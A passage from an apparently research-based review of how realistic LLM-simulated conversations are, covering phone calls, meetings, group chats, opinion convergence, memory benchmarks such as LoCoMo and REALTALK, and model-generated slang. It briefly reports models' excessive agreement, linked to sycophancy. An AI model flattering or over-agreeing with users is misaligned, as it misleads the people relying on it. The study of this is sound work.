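The two models whose calls came closest to human ones in turn length and linguistic alignment fooled the fewest readers. This ranking is shaky because the excerpts came from only four or five calls per set, but it suggests that a simulator could come close to human averages and still produce conversations that people recognise as artificial.

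*OSynth* (2026), a newer study of synthetic meetings, found some similar giveaways. Researchers asked people who work in meeting transcription to pick out synthetic excerpts. Those who succeeded mentioned agendas that speakers spelled out too fully, almost no overlapping speech and unusually clean changes of topic. When GPT-5.4 judged whole transcripts one at a time, it correctly identified all 50 real meetings but only 9 of the 50 synthetic ones. A model that misses so many synthetic transcripts would be a poor check on whether simulated dialogue is realistic.

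### Do models adapt to their partners?

Other researchers have tried to separate adaptation from mere resemblance, and their results partly disagree with those of Mayor and colleagues.

Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, had GPT-4o talk to itself about what makes a good day. They gave the speakers different "language personas", so that each pair started with different grammatical habits. They took grammatical rules from the second half of a conversation and checked whether the partner had used them in the first half. As a baseline, they checked for the same rules in an unrelated conversation.

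In GPT-4o's conversations, the odds of finding a rule of average frequency were about 22% higher in the same conversation than in an unrelated one. In the human calls from Switchboard, they were about 26% higher. By this measure, GPT-4o adapted about as much as people did, with no sign of exaggeration.

Mayor and colleagues compared neighbouring turns and had no baseline of this kind, so their scores include any resemblance the two speakers had from the start. The two studies also used different topics and versions of GPT. Their findings are compatible if models adapt their grammar at a roughly human rate over a long conversation but also echo the previous turn too closely.

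Real chats with AI suggest that models over-adapt, at least in some ways. Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026), in *Who Accommodates Whom?*, studied 1,319 conversations between people and GPT-4o. They counted function words, such as pronouns, articles and prepositions, which reflect style more than topic. They measured how much closer each message's function words were to those in the partner's previous message than to those in a message from a random conversation. The gap was 1.8 times as large for GPT-4o as for its users. GPT-4o adapted most in its first reply and then stayed level, whereas users moved towards it gradually, and only in their use of "I" and "you" words.

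The same method showed, surprisingly, that Switchboard callers' function words resembled their own partner's slightly less than a random stranger's. This need not contradict the result of Kandra and colleagues, because callers may pick up each other's sentence patterns while using different pronouns, for example when one tells a story and the other reacts. Chen and colleagues also warn against comparing the size of the effects in chats and calls, because the users' typed messages averaged 324 words, including long pasted passages, while the telephone turns averaged 18.

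*Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) avoided some of this problem by using written conversations between people as the baseline. Its AI conversations were with older versions of ChatGPT, in eight languages. In English, ChatGPT was 44 percentage points more likely than usual to use a common noun if the user had just used it. The increase was 14 points for users replying to ChatGPT and 10 to 13 points for people talking to each other. The tendency did not consistently grow or shrink during a conversation. Blevins points out that this is compatible with gradual convergence, since two speakers who keep making small adjustments can end up more alike.

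If a model playing a customer picks up an assistant's terms more readily than a real customer would, a test with simulated users may miss confusion over those terms. None of these studies tested whether that happens.

Results on sentence complexity are also mixed. *Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study from November, examined features such as how deeply the parts of a sentence are nested. It tested whether the difference between two speakers shrank during a conversation more often than it would if the turns were in random order. This happened in four of five collections of human dialogue, although one of the four passed only a lenient statistical test. Chats between people and language models showed no such pattern.

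The researchers then compared the speakers' whole profiles, so that one person's deeper nesting could correspond to the other's longer links between words. In this comparison, the chats with models converged strongly, but only one of the human collections did. The researchers did not separate the models by type or size, so we can't tell from the results whether newer models behave differently.

These studies make it hard to claim that models generally adapt too much or too little. The evidence that they adapt too much is strongest for the reuse of a partner's words from one turn to the next. A developer who wants a realistic simulated user would need to check each kind of linguistic alignment separately against people using the same medium.

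### Was it fair to ask for speech?

The main objection to the telephone study is that the researchers asked text models to imitate speech. These models learned mostly from writing, where "uh-huh" is rare. People who type can reread a message and take their time replying, so they need such signals less, and a simulated customer for a typed help desk may never need them.

Mayor and colleagues chose speech because most earlier comparisons had used chat. They agree that speech and chat are fundamentally different and that training on more spoken conversation might help, though transcripts are scarce and earlier attempts have had little success. They doubt that better prompts could fix everything, since their extra instructions often produced the right words in the wrong places.

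The objection is strong for the small words and fairly strong for the openings and closings. It is weaker for turn length, because GPT-4 also used nearly three times as many words per turn as people did in SOTOPIA's text conversations. It also doesn't explain the excessive agreement, which Mayor and colleagues connect with sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter and agree with users.

Models also over-match outside imitated phone calls. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) had 16 open models replace one speaker's lines in written dialogues, film scripts and radio interviews. In 79% of their comparisons, the models reused significantly more of the previous turn's words than the original human replies did. Models trained to follow instructions generally did this less than models without that training. The interviews were partly an exception,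 and none of the material was spontaneous conversation.

Some features of speech are easier to imitate than the telephone study suggests. In *DUPLEXGEN* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a language model rewrote typed dialogues in a spoken style. Fillers such as "um" made up 3.5% of the words in the users' lines, close to Switchboard's 3.9%. But the lines had less than a third as many repeated words as Switchboard.

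No one appears to have repeated the full telephone study with newer models. The closest test of the small words is in *Prompts versus Rules* (2026) by Wang, Khasanova and colleagues, who work for the phone software company Dialpad and propose their own rule-based alternative to prompting. Without instructions, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview produced almost no fillers. When told to use disfluencies in most sentences, both produced about 75 fillers per 1,000 words. Gemini put 60% of them at the start of a turn, much as Claude had done with "oh", while GPT-5 put 38% there.

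The Dialpad team also examined τ-Voice, an existing test in which simulated callers talk to a voice agent. The callers interrupted 219 times but took only 13 of 1,277 opportunities to make a listening sound such as "mm-hmm". The low count may be partly due to the callers' instructions, which were to stay silent when in doubt. The team had no human calls for comparison, so they could not say what numbers would be right.

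In *People Making Conversation*, Bastani and Modarressi (2026) placed several models that process speech directly at points in recorded, unscripted conversations and compared what the models did with what the person had done. At pauses where the human listener had stayed silent, GPT Realtime, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and Grok Voice almost always responded, usually after the speaker had resumed. This was largely due to settings that trigger a reply after a short silence. PersonaPlex and Moshi, which listen and speak at the same time, stayed silent at 22% and 39% of the pauses, respectively.

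When it was their turn, all the systems also spoke for longer than the person had, typically 1.4 times as long for Grok and more than three times as long for GPT Realtime and Gemini. The test used only moments when the human listener either stayed silent or gave a full reply, so it can't show whether speech models have learned when to say "uh-huh".

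## Meetings and debates: how often people misunderstand, evade and interrupt

People in meetings misunderstand each other, dodge questions, wander off the subject and talk over one another. Kamoi and colleagues (2026) built a framework called CoCoEval to count how often this happens in human and simulated conversations. Their paper, *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, tests whether the transcripts differ, but not whether the differences change a model's score or rank.

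### The task and its sources

In CoCoEval, a model reads 30 turns of a human conversation and writes the next 30. It also gets a summary of what came earlier and a profile of how each participant talks, what they want and what they think of the others. The researchers compare the model's turns with what the people went on to say, using averages over 300 conversations, 50 from each of six sources, because any one conversation could have gone differently.

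Three of the sources are meetings that would have taken place anyway. *QMSum* (2021), a collection made for testing automatic summaries, supplied two of them, weekly research meetings at an institute in Berkeley and meetings of parliamentary committees. The third is the monthly meetings of the National Capital Planning Commission, a US government agency. A fourth source is public Oxford-style debates, in which the audience votes to decide the winner (*Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates*, 2016).

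Researchers staged the other two. In the "business" meetings, which Carletta (2006) describes in *Announcing the AMI Meeting Corpus*, four people spend a day role-playing a design team developing a television remote control. According to the AMI Corpus website, none of them is a professional designer, so the organisers train them at the start and e-mail them hints. Carletta argues that people engage fully in a careful role-play, and that such groups are easier to study because they lack years of personal history. Critics of simulated dialogue object partly to the absence of that history. For the last source, Fan, Pool and colleagues (2024), in *Topic-Conversation Relevance (TCR) Dataset and Benchmarks*, invited groups of four to debate a set topic on a video call for about half an hour, and software transcribed the calls.

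So a third of the human conversations are not authentic dialogue.

### Ten behaviours

Kamoi and colleagues count five inconsistent behaviours: contradicting oneself, misunderstanding someone, getting a fact wrong, repeating what is already clear, and adding redundant information. The five uncollaborative ones are answering only part of a question, leaving one's intent unclear, going off topic, interrupting, and continuing to disagree despite evidence or consensus.

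The counts come from a model judge, o4-mini. In one of the remote-control meetings, somebody said the team already needed a particular chip for the speaker. The industrial designer replied, "Well, I'm not very sure. Maybe that's a different one," which the judge marked as an incomplete answer. Later the designer said a plain, uncurved shape would be too dull, and the project manager responded, "It's too dull. Yeah." The judge marked this as repetition.

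The second label is debatable, because echoing someone's words is an ordinary way of grounding, as in Clark and Brennan's exchange about the car. The judge's instructions include a confirming question, "So you will bring the documents, right?", as an example of needless repetition. CoCoEval therefore counts some grounding as a fault. People and models can still be compared on this label, but a high count doesn't always indicate a problem.

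GPT-4.1's continuation of the same meeting is much more efficient than the real one. The participants confirm the chip, the buttons and the rubber body, give each other deadlines, and close the meeting within 30 turns, although the prompt told the model not to finish the conversation. The real team spent much of the corresponding 30 turns discussing whether infrared light bounces off walls.

### Ratings under three kinds of instruction

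The judge also rated each continuation from 1 to 10 for consistency (whether the turns fit each other and what came before) and collaborativeness (whether people build on each other's contributions). Human conversations averaged 5.2 for consistency and 5.7 for collaborativeness. The table gives the models' ratings in the same order.

| Model and method | One turn per request | Five turns per request | 30 turns per request |
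|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, plain prompt | 8.2, 8.6 | 9.6, 9.6 | 9.5, 9.7 |
| GPT-5.1, plain prompt | 9.2, 9.2 | 9.7, 9.8 | 9.8, 9.9 |
| Claude Opus 4, plain prompt | 9.8, 9.9 | 9.8, 9.9 | not tested |
| GPT-4.1, prompt listing the behaviours | 1.3, 1.3 | 2.8, 2.9 | 9.3, 9.4 |
| GPT-5.1, prompt listing the behaviours | 4.6, 4.5 | 6.5, 6.5 | 9.3, 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4, prompt listing the behaviours | 1.5, 1.4 | 1.7, 1.6 | not tested |
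| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 5.3, 5.7 | 6.6, 7.2 | 6.3, 6.7 |

The plain prompt already asked for human-like conversation in each speaker's own style. All three models date from 2025, and nobody appears to have published a repeat with the leading models of late 2026.

For the first remedy, the researchers described the ten behaviours in the prompt and asked the models to produce them about as often as they had occurred in the conversation so far. When GPT-4.1 and Claude wrote one turn at a time, their ratings fell below 2, far worse than people's. One likely reason is that the model rereads the list before every turn and so has 30 chances to act on it. When GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 wrote all 30 turns at once, the same instructions had almost no effect.

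Zhou and colleagues left open whether their scripts scored so well partly because one model wrote many turns at once. CoCoEval also bears on this question. It gives the model every participant's profile in all conditions and changes only the number of turns per request, and it finds that writing many turns at once is enough by itself to make a conversation smoother.

The second remedy, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 1,450 human examples, seemed to work. With one turn per request, the ratings came within 0.1 of the human ones.

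### How the average rating hid the repetition

The fine-tuned model reached the human rating, but the counts show that its faults were different. The next table gives the average number of turns showing each behaviour in a 30-turn continuation. Both versions of GPT-4.1 wrote one turn per request.

| Behaviour | People | GPT-4.1, plain prompt | GPT-4.1, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear intent | 1.35 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
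| Incomplete answer | 1.24 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Off topic | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Repetition | 0.71 | 1.07 | 3.76 |
| Interruption | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Redundant information | 0.38 | 1.46 | 2.44 |
| Misunderstanding | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Self-contradiction | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Factual error | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Persistent disagreement | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.08 |

The fine-tuned model repeated itself about five times as often as people did, but left its intent unclear less than half as often. A single rating does not distinguish between these faults. In one of the model's remote-control meetings, the speakers say "Exactly", "Yeah, that makes sense", "That's right", "Alright" and "Okay" in succession. Repetition was worst in the research meetings, averaging nine repetitive turns out of 30. A setting that discourages the model from reusing recent words reduced the repetition but did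 not eliminate it.

GPT-5.1 had a similar problem when it wrote one turn at a time with the behaviours listed in its prompt, although its ratings of 4.6 and 4.5 look roughly human. In one research meeting it wrote, a PhD student misunderstands what the professor wants to do with a speech detector, the professor corrects him, and another student then makes nearly the same mistake.

Fine-tuning helped GPT-4.1 reproduce some differences between settings. Without it, the model did not simulate incomplete answers in parliamentary committees or interruptions in public debates. After fine-tuning, its committees gave incomplete answers about 2.1 times per continuation, close to the human 2.6, and its debaters interrupted each other about once, compared with 1.8 times for people.

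In a case closer to the testing of assistants, Kamoi and colleagues also took 25 long chats that people had held with chatbots and shared publicly, and had GPT-4.1 take over as the user. The real users persistently disagreed with the chatbot in 0.92 turns per continuation and misunderstood something in 0.48, compared with 0.20 and zero for the simulated users. The simulated users also repeated themselves more than twice as often as the real ones. The sample is small, and people may be more likely to share a chat that went wrong, but a simulated user that never misunderstands anything would not test an assistant's ability to explain itself.

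### How far to trust the counts

Five PhD students checked the judge by marking 1,080 turns themselves. The judge marked unclear intent in 42 turns, compared with an average of about 10 for the students, and incomplete answers in 38, compared with 17. These are the two most common behaviours in the human conversations, making up nearly half of everything the judge marked there. In the remote-control meeting, for instance, the judge marked the designer's intent as unclear when he called an option "the best of two worlds", though he had just explained what was wrong with the two alternatives.

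The judge also missed things. It found 12 interruptions where the students found 33, which made interruption the commonest behaviour by their count.

Some categories may be too vague to count. The researchers compared each student's counts with the average of the other four, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Agreement was 0.73 for interruptions but only 0.21 for self-contradictions and 0.00 for misunderstandings. The counts also depend on the judge. On the same turns, GPT-5.1 found no misunderstandings, and it found 91 cases of repetition where the students had found 18.

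Cleaning the transcripts may have removed some evidence of interruptions. The transcripts of the remote-control and research meetings included every "um" and false start, so the researchers had o4-mini delete fillers, needless repetition and unfinished sentences. The judge then found no interruptions in the human versions of either. People do interrupt each other in meetings, and an unfinished sentence is often the only sign of it in a transcript. The researchers checked that three different models cleaned the text in much the same way, but all three could have deleted the same signs.

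The video-call debates, however, raised the human figures. They contain about 12 marked behaviours per 30 turns, more than any other source, and account for over half of all cases of unclear intent. Transcription software errors may explain some of this.

None of these problems seems large enough to explain away the main result. Even without the two staged sources, and without counting repetition and redundancy, which models produce often, the judge found the other eight behaviours about 3.1 times per continuation in human talk and 0.6 times in GPT-4.1's continuations under the plain prompt. The exact human frequencies are much less certain, and a developer would need them to tune a simulator.

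### The "Utopian illusion"

*Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (Bian, Han and colleagues, 2025) looked for similar smoothness in casual group chat. The researchers ran 4,400 simulated conversations with eight models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, including GPT-4o and o3. Each group had two to eight members, or up to 32 for one small Llama model. Every speaker had a social role, such as a 34-year-old marketing coordinator, but no goal to pursue. Speakers took turns in a fixed order, writing two or three sentences or staying silent.

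The researchers then used a program called LIWC, which counts words in psychological categories. Compared with people, the models used fewer words of disagreement and negation, fewer emotional and informal words, and fewer words about social life. They used more words about thinking ("because", "know") and about achievement, power and reward. Their messages also scored as more positive in tone on a separate measure. The two models built for step-by-step reasoning, o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, were less positive than the rest, and o3's tone did not differ significantly from that of one of the two human collections.

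In an example written by o3, five people discuss whether scientists should bring back extinct species. The first speaker would rather protect living animals, and the others agree. By turn 10 they all support a cautious trial, and by turn 21 they have set a date to restore a turtle habitat together. Their profiles place them in Atlanta, Chicago, Seattle, Ohio and Orlando, but nobody mentions the distance between them.

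The human comparison is weak because it uses typed chats between pairs of paid strangers, not groups. In one of the two collections, the pairs had to get to know each other in character, which probably encouraged informal and social words. The simulated groups often debated set questions, such as whether national security requires government surveillance, which would encourage words about reasoning. But these debates should also have produced more disagreement, so the shortage of disagreement in the simulated groups is harder to dismiss.

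Bian and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences is partly responsible. In two collections of rated chatbot answers, the answers people preferred were more positive in tone than those they rejected, though this is only a correlation.

CoCoEval reports an exception in the Oxford-style debates, where GPT-4.1 with the plain prompt showed persistent disagreement 1.40 times per continuation, compared with 0.34 for the human debaters. Models can keep up an argument when their role requires it, but no role required this in the chats that Bian and colleagues ran.

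### Agreement as an outcome

A conversation can sound too pleasant and still end where a human one would. Two further studies compared the endings.

For *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) recruited 697 groups of four Americans to discuss controversial statements, such as "Euthanasia can be justified". Members posted their views, chatted with each of the others in turn, and reported their private opinions before and after. Seven models then simulated the same people, given each person's background and initial opinion. Opinions converged much more strongly in the simulated groups than in the human ones. Fine-tuning three small models on the human messages brought convergence closer to the human level, even for new groups and new topics.

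This result looks more encouraging than the fine-tuning results in CoCoEval, but the two studies measured different things. Chuang and colleagues mainly tracked the speakers' positions, and a model could get the positions right while constantly repeating itself.

A newer model also tended to converge. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) used the 2026 model deepseek-v4-flash to replay 100 human groups that had worked on the Wason task, a logic puzzle about which of four cards to turn over. Each agent started with one real participant's first answer. Of the 45 groups in which every human had spoken, 51% ended in full agreement, compared with 85% of the simulations of the same groups in the model's chat mode and 96% in its reasoning mode.

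When Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with words such as "maple" and "lantern", the reasoning agents still agreed in 99% of groups, but in 74% of all groups they agreed on a wrong answer, so they weren't agreeing only because they had found the right one.

Shao also found that the human figure depends heavily on the scoring. It was 24% when a silent member's last recorded answer counted, and 57% when only people who had posted counted. About a fifth of the participants never posted, while the agents almost always did. A careless comparison could have given a gap of 72 points for the reasoning mode, while the fairer one gives 44.

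### Human frequencies or enough difficult moments?

A simulation meant to predict what a society will do needs roughly the right amount of conflict. Bian and colleagues give the example of panic buying in a health crisis, where agents who discuss the matter calmly would give false reassurance. But Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2026) argue in *Too human to model* that agents can be too expressive and detailed for a model, which is supposed to simplify. A simulation of panic buying has to include panic, for example, but it could probably leave out interruptions.

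If a test produces a single score, the frequency of behaviours such as misunderstanding can change which assistant scores higher. Suppose assistant A solves 90% of problems when the conversation goes smoothly and 60% when the customer misunderstands something, while assistant B solves 85% and 80%. If one customer in ten misunderstands, A scores 87% and B scores 84.5%. If half of them do, A scores 75% and B scores 82.5%. A would score higher on a test whose simulated customers never misunderstand, however often real customers do.

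But people do not show these behaviours at one general rate that a developer could copy. The judge counted 1.3 instances of the ten behaviours per 30 turns in the planning commission and 12 in the video-call debates. A developer would have to measure the rate in the setting where the assistant will work.

The alternative is to include difficult conversations deliberately and report their results separately. Shim, Song and colleagues (2026) did this in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* because existing simulated users were too cooperative. Their simulated users ask for services that don't exist, digress, lose patience or send incomplete messages, but still supply everything the agent needs to finish the task. Leading agents succeeded significantly less often with these users, and each behaviour exposed different weaknesses in the agents, such as inventing more information.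 Developers can later weight the separate results by how often each behaviour occurs in real conversations.

This seems the better choice for most tests of assistants. A test that matched human frequencies would need many turns to capture a few rare events, since the judge found persistent disagreement in only about 28 of the 9,000 human turns in CoCoEval. But the separate results are useful only if the difficult moments resemble human ones. An assistant might fail with a simulated user who, like GPT-5.1's students, repeats the same misunderstanding after every correction, yet do well with a person who needs to hear the explanation twice.

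## Three weeks of private messages: how closeness and mood develop

A phone call or half an hour of a meeting shows little about how a relationship develops, because closeness and trust usually take longer to change. Two collections of conversations, LoCoMo and REALTALK, each follow pairs of speakers over many sessions. Language models wrote the messages in LoCoMo, and people wrote those in REALTALK. Researchers have compared the emotional style of the two collections to test whether the transcripts differ. They have also tested how well models remember what the speakers told each other, which helps to show whether using real conversation changes the models' scores.

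### LoCoMo, a memory test built from generated conversations

Maharana and colleagues released LoCoMo in 2024, and *The Sleeping Agent* (2026) calls it the standard benchmark for long-term conversational memory. Models generated each conversation from two invented personas and a timeline of events in their lives, and human annotators checked the messages. The commonly used version has ten conversations, which average about 600 turns and 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) over as many as 32 sessions.

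The model under test reads or searches a conversation, then answers questions. *ContextFact* (2026) uses 1,540 questions: 841 need a single fact, 282 need several facts put together, 321 concern dates or the order of events, and 96 also need some general knowledge. Researchers often leave out a further group of trick questions that the conversation doesn't answer.

LoCoMo doesn't score social skill, so stilted dialogue matters to it only if it makes the facts easier or harder to find.

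### REALTALK: ten people and ten conversations

For REALTALK (2025), researchers recruited ten English speakers in the United States, aged 18 to 25. Each chatted with two of the others on a messaging app for 16 to 21 days. The ten conversations average roughly 17,000 tokens, or 20,700 by the count in *H-Mem* (2026), a paper on memory systems.

The participants made typos and wrote "dunno" and "imo". Half of their replies came within about two minutes, but the average was 21 minutes, and one gap lasted almost 28 hours. They often sent several messages in a row, and one person sent 68 before getting an answer. The researchers contrast this with generated dialogue, which lacks such gaps and bursts.

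REALTALK describes its chats as authentic, but participants were told to be friendly, asked for 50 messages a day and paid $20 an hour. Someone who was bored or annoyed could not go quiet for a week, and people may behave differently when they know a conversation is staged. The chats are therefore probably warmer and chattier than most private messaging. If models sound too warm even compared with these chats, the gap could be larger for ordinary ones.

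### Measuring emotion, grounding, empathy and intimacy

The researchers first joined up consecutive messages from the same person, then had software label each combined message. They used four main measures.

**Variety of emotion.** A classifier assigns each message one of 11 emotions, such as joy, anger or fear. The score is the entropy of a person's labels:

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the share of the person's messages that have emotion x. Suppose someone sends eight messages, of which four are joyful, two angry and two fearful. The shares are ½, ¼ and ¼, so the entropy is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits. Eight joyful messages would score 0, and an even spread over all 11 emotions would score about 3.5.

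**Grounding frequency** is the share of messages in which the speaker asks a clarifying question, follows up on something or checks their understanding. GPT-4o-mini classifies each message. "I completely understand your point" doesn't count, because the speaker isn't seeking information.

GPT-4o-mini scores the empathy of each message from 0 to 6, with up to 2 points each for expressing warmth or concern, showing an understanding of the other person's feelings, and exploring those feelings. This score overlaps with grounding frequency, since a question like "How did that make you feel?" can raise both.

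**Growth of intimacy.** A classifier rates how intimate each message is. The researchers average each speaker's ratings for each session and fit a straight line through the averages. The line's slope shows whether the speaker's messages became more intimate over the sessions.

The emotion and intimacy classifiers were trained on Twitter posts, which people mostly write for an audience, so the classifiers may misclassify a joke between two people who have been chatting for two weeks.

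### People varied more, but most did not grow closer

The researchers found that people expressed a wider range of emotions than LoCoMo's speakers, who showed what the researchers call excessive empathy. People also differed a lot from one another, more than LoCoMo's speakers did. The sizes of these gaps are hard to state because LoCoMo's scores appear only in a chart, while the people's are listed individually.

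The listed scores cover eight of the ten conversations, with two speakers in each. Emotional variety ranges from 1.04 to 2.74 bits and empathy from 0.87 to 3.53 points. The ten participants formed three circles, two of three people and one of four, and chatted only within their own circle. Much of the spread in scores comes from a large difference between the circle of four and the other two. The table gives averages of the listed scores.

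| Measure | Circle of four | Other six people |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of emotion | 1.2 bits | 2.5 bits |
| Empathy, out of 6 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Messages with grounding | 42% | 12% |
| Messages with the same sentiment (positive, negative or neutral) as the speaker's last one | 71% | 46% |

The researchers present a narrow range of emotion and a lot of empathy as typical of models, yet four of their ten human participants also wrote this way. Perhaps these four took the instruction to be friendly more seriously, or picked up the habit from each other. Either way, the human figures depend heavily on who took part. Ten conversations within three circles are also much weaker evidence than ten unconnected ones.

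The intimacy scores are more surprising because they fell more often than they rose, though three weeks of daily messages ought to show a relationship developing. Of the 16 listed slopes, ten are negative, one is zero and five are positive. Four of the positive slopes belong to two conversations in the circle of four. Even the steepest rise, 0.001 per session, adds up to only about 0.02 over three weeks. When a model tried to write a participant's next message, the intimacy rating of the model's message was typically off by 0.06.

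REALTALK does not show that people generally grow closer while models do not. The participants may have become closer in ways the classifier missed, such as needing fewer words or teasing each other. They may also have had little reason to become closer, since nothing depended on whether they got on.

No one appears to have repeated the emotional comparison with dialogue from the leading models of late 2026. *MemArena* (2026), which presents a newer simulated collection for testing personal assistants, compares some simpler features. Its messages are about three times as long as REALTALK's, but only 1.3 times as long once consecutive messages from the same speaker are joined. The paper also scores how much the longer messages in a collection repeat each other's wording, with higher scores meaning more repetition. LoCoMo scores 0.254 and the new collection 0.218, level with the most repetitive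 of the human-written collections. Generated text can evidently be less repetitive than LoCoMo's, but *MemArena* cautions that this check does not measure social realism.

### One person with two partners

Each participant had two partners, so the researchers could check how much a person's style depended on the partner. They reported the differences on a scale that, judging by the listed scores, runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (the full range found among the participants).

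Growth of intimacy changed most, by 0.28 on average, while emotional variety and empathy each changed by about 0.1. Some participants hardly changed, but one had a grounding frequency of 27% with one partner and 15% with the other. This participant also described their own feelings or thoughts in 10% of messages to the first partner and 3% to the second.

The result for intimacy makes sense because it takes two people to become close. The findings suggest that a simulated user with a fixed persona could capture a person's usual range of emotion fairly well, but not how that person would get on with a particular partner. The small shifts in the other measures may partly reflect the closed circles, in which a person's two partners often had similar styles.

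### Continuing a chat as a particular person

The researchers also tested whether a model could imitate a participant. They gave it the conversation so far, asked it to write that person's next message, and compared the result with the message the person had sent. In a second version, they first fine-tuned the model on the person's other conversation.

| How the model's message compared with the real one | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
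|---|---|---|
| Agreed on whether to include grounding | 40% | 62% |
| Agreed on whether to reflect on own feelings or thoughts | 62% | 77% |
| Same sentiment | 53% | 59% |
| Same emotion | 43% | 46% |
| Average error in empathy, out of 6 | 1.80 | 1.24 |
| Average error in intimacy | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Overlap in wording, where 1 is identical | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Fine-tuning taught the model something about how each person wrote, but not what they would say. It did not help with intimacy, which the researchers thought was because intimacy develops between two people and doesn't come from one person's style. Giving the model more of the conversation to read made no clear difference, so it apparently could not learn a style just by reading examples.

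Almost all the gain came from the six people outside the circle of four. For them, the average error in empathy fell from 2.2 to 1.2, while for the circle it started at 1.2 and stayed about the same. The model's default style seems to have suited those four from the start.

Even after fine-tuning, the model probably asked too many questions. Its agreement with the six on grounding rose from 33% to 67%, but only about 12% of their messages contained any grounding, so a model that never asked or checked anything would have agreed with them nearly 90% of the time.

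### Does real conversation make a memory test harder?

Annotators wrote 728 questions about the REALTALK conversations, following LoCoMo's procedure. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini answered them, and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. GPT-4o answered about 63% correctly when given the whole conversation, but only about 38% when given just a list of the main events that annotators had noted. Many commercial chatbots rely on similar short notes to remember their users, and such notes evidently leave out much of what people later ask about.

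*REMem* (2026) tested several memory systems on both LoCoMo and REALTALK and reports that all of them scored lower on REALTALK. It attributes this to the noise and casual wording of real conversation. On REALTALK, a model that read everything scored 65.1%, and the best version of the paper's own system scored 65.3%. A system that searched for relevant passages scored 59.5%, and Mem0, which stores extracted facts, scored 14.3%. The overall pattern was similar on LoCoMo, so there is little sign that real conversation changes which memory system scores best.

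The lower scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because the questions differ too. About 55% of the 1,540 LoCoMo questions need only a single fact, and REALTALK has no such category. A system that correctly answered 90% of single-fact questions and 65% of all others would score about 79% on LoCoMo and 65% on REALTALK, even if slang and typos had no effect. The REALTALK conversations are also somewhat longer. A fairer test, which nobody appears to have run, would ask the same questions about the original REALTALK chats and about versions that a model had rewritten in tidy prose with the facts unchanged.

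LoCoMo's scores also have problems. Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026) found 99 errors in the answers to the 1,540 questions, or 6.4%, and reports that the model judge accepted up to 63% of deliberately wrong answers. *Mnemosyne* (2025) had already reported inaccurate reference answers, and *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) argues that some questions test reasoning more than memory. Because of the answer errors, a system that got everything right would score only about 94% with a strict judge. *APEX-MEM* (2026) reports 88.88%, which leaves little room for improvement. *Convomem Benchmark* (2025) reports that simple file operations reached 74% and questions whether LoCoMo can separate sophisticated memory systems from trivial ones.

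Researchers still use LoCoMo. *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (November 2026) runs its questions with GPT-5.6 Luna, a far newer model than those in the original REALTALK tests. *Locomo-Plus* (2026) extends the test to goals and preferences that a speaker never states. These are closer to what a friend has to remember, but they too are invented.

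## Slang: the terms people use and the terms models invent

Critics also find slang missing from simulated dialogue. *How do Language Models Generate Slang* (Wu and Sun, 2025) compares slang from people with slang from models, but its human examples come from a dictionary rather than conversations. The study tests whether the terms differ but does not test whether the difference changes a model's score or rank.

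### What slang does

Slang is informal vocabulary that people use in everyday talk and avoid in formal writing. Much of it belongs to particular groups, such as students or the players of one video game. Using a group's slang shows that a speaker belongs and can keep outsiders from understanding. Slang also lets speakers distance themselves from official or adult ways of talking, and some of it is fun to say. It can be valuable because it lacks official approval. In the 1960s, the linguist William Labov observed that working-class speakers kept using forms they considered inferior. He suggested that these forms had a "covert prestige" and helped create a group identity.

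Slang dates quickly, partly because a word that marks out teenagers stops doing so once their parents and advertisers use it, so teenagers need a new one. Connie Eble, a linguist who studied American college slang, wrote about its "ephemerality" in 1989. Language models learn from text collected up to a certain date, so their slang is always at risk of being out of date.

### Real entries and generated ones

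Wu and Sun took 9,115 entries from the Online Slang Dictionary, one for each term. Each entry has a term, a definition and an example. "Bruddah", for instance, is another spelling of "brother", as in "Safe, my bruddah." They then had GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B, a small open model, write 58,197 entries in the same format.

They either gave the model a definition from the dictionary and asked for a term to fit it, or let the model choose the meaning as well. In each case, they told the model to make up a new word, told it to give an existing word a new meaning, or let it choose between the two. The table gives one of GPT-4o's terms for each combination.

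| | New word | Existing word | Free choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning given | "baebs", an endearing form of "babe" | "hubcap", a partner who keeps your world running smoothly | "scoot", to leave |
| Meaning free | "zorkmingle", a quirky social gathering | "bathrobe", a feeling of being relaxed | "cringeflash", embarrassment at an awkward memory |

Given a free choice, both models mostly made up new words, whereas the dictionary had a more even mix of new and reused ones. One sentence in the paper says that GPT-4o produced only 3 new words in 1,000 when it also chose the meaning, but the rest of that paragraph describes a strong preference for new words, so 3 is presumably the number of reused ones. GPT-4o reused words more often when it had to express meanings from the dictionary, but still less often than people did.

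The prompts may explain much of this preference. Wu and Sun told the model that it was a "creative slang dictionary generator", asked it for "novel slang usages" and banned terms already on the list, whereas the dictionary's entries record slang already in use. People given the same instructions might also have invented words like "zorkmingle", but Wu and Sun did not test this.

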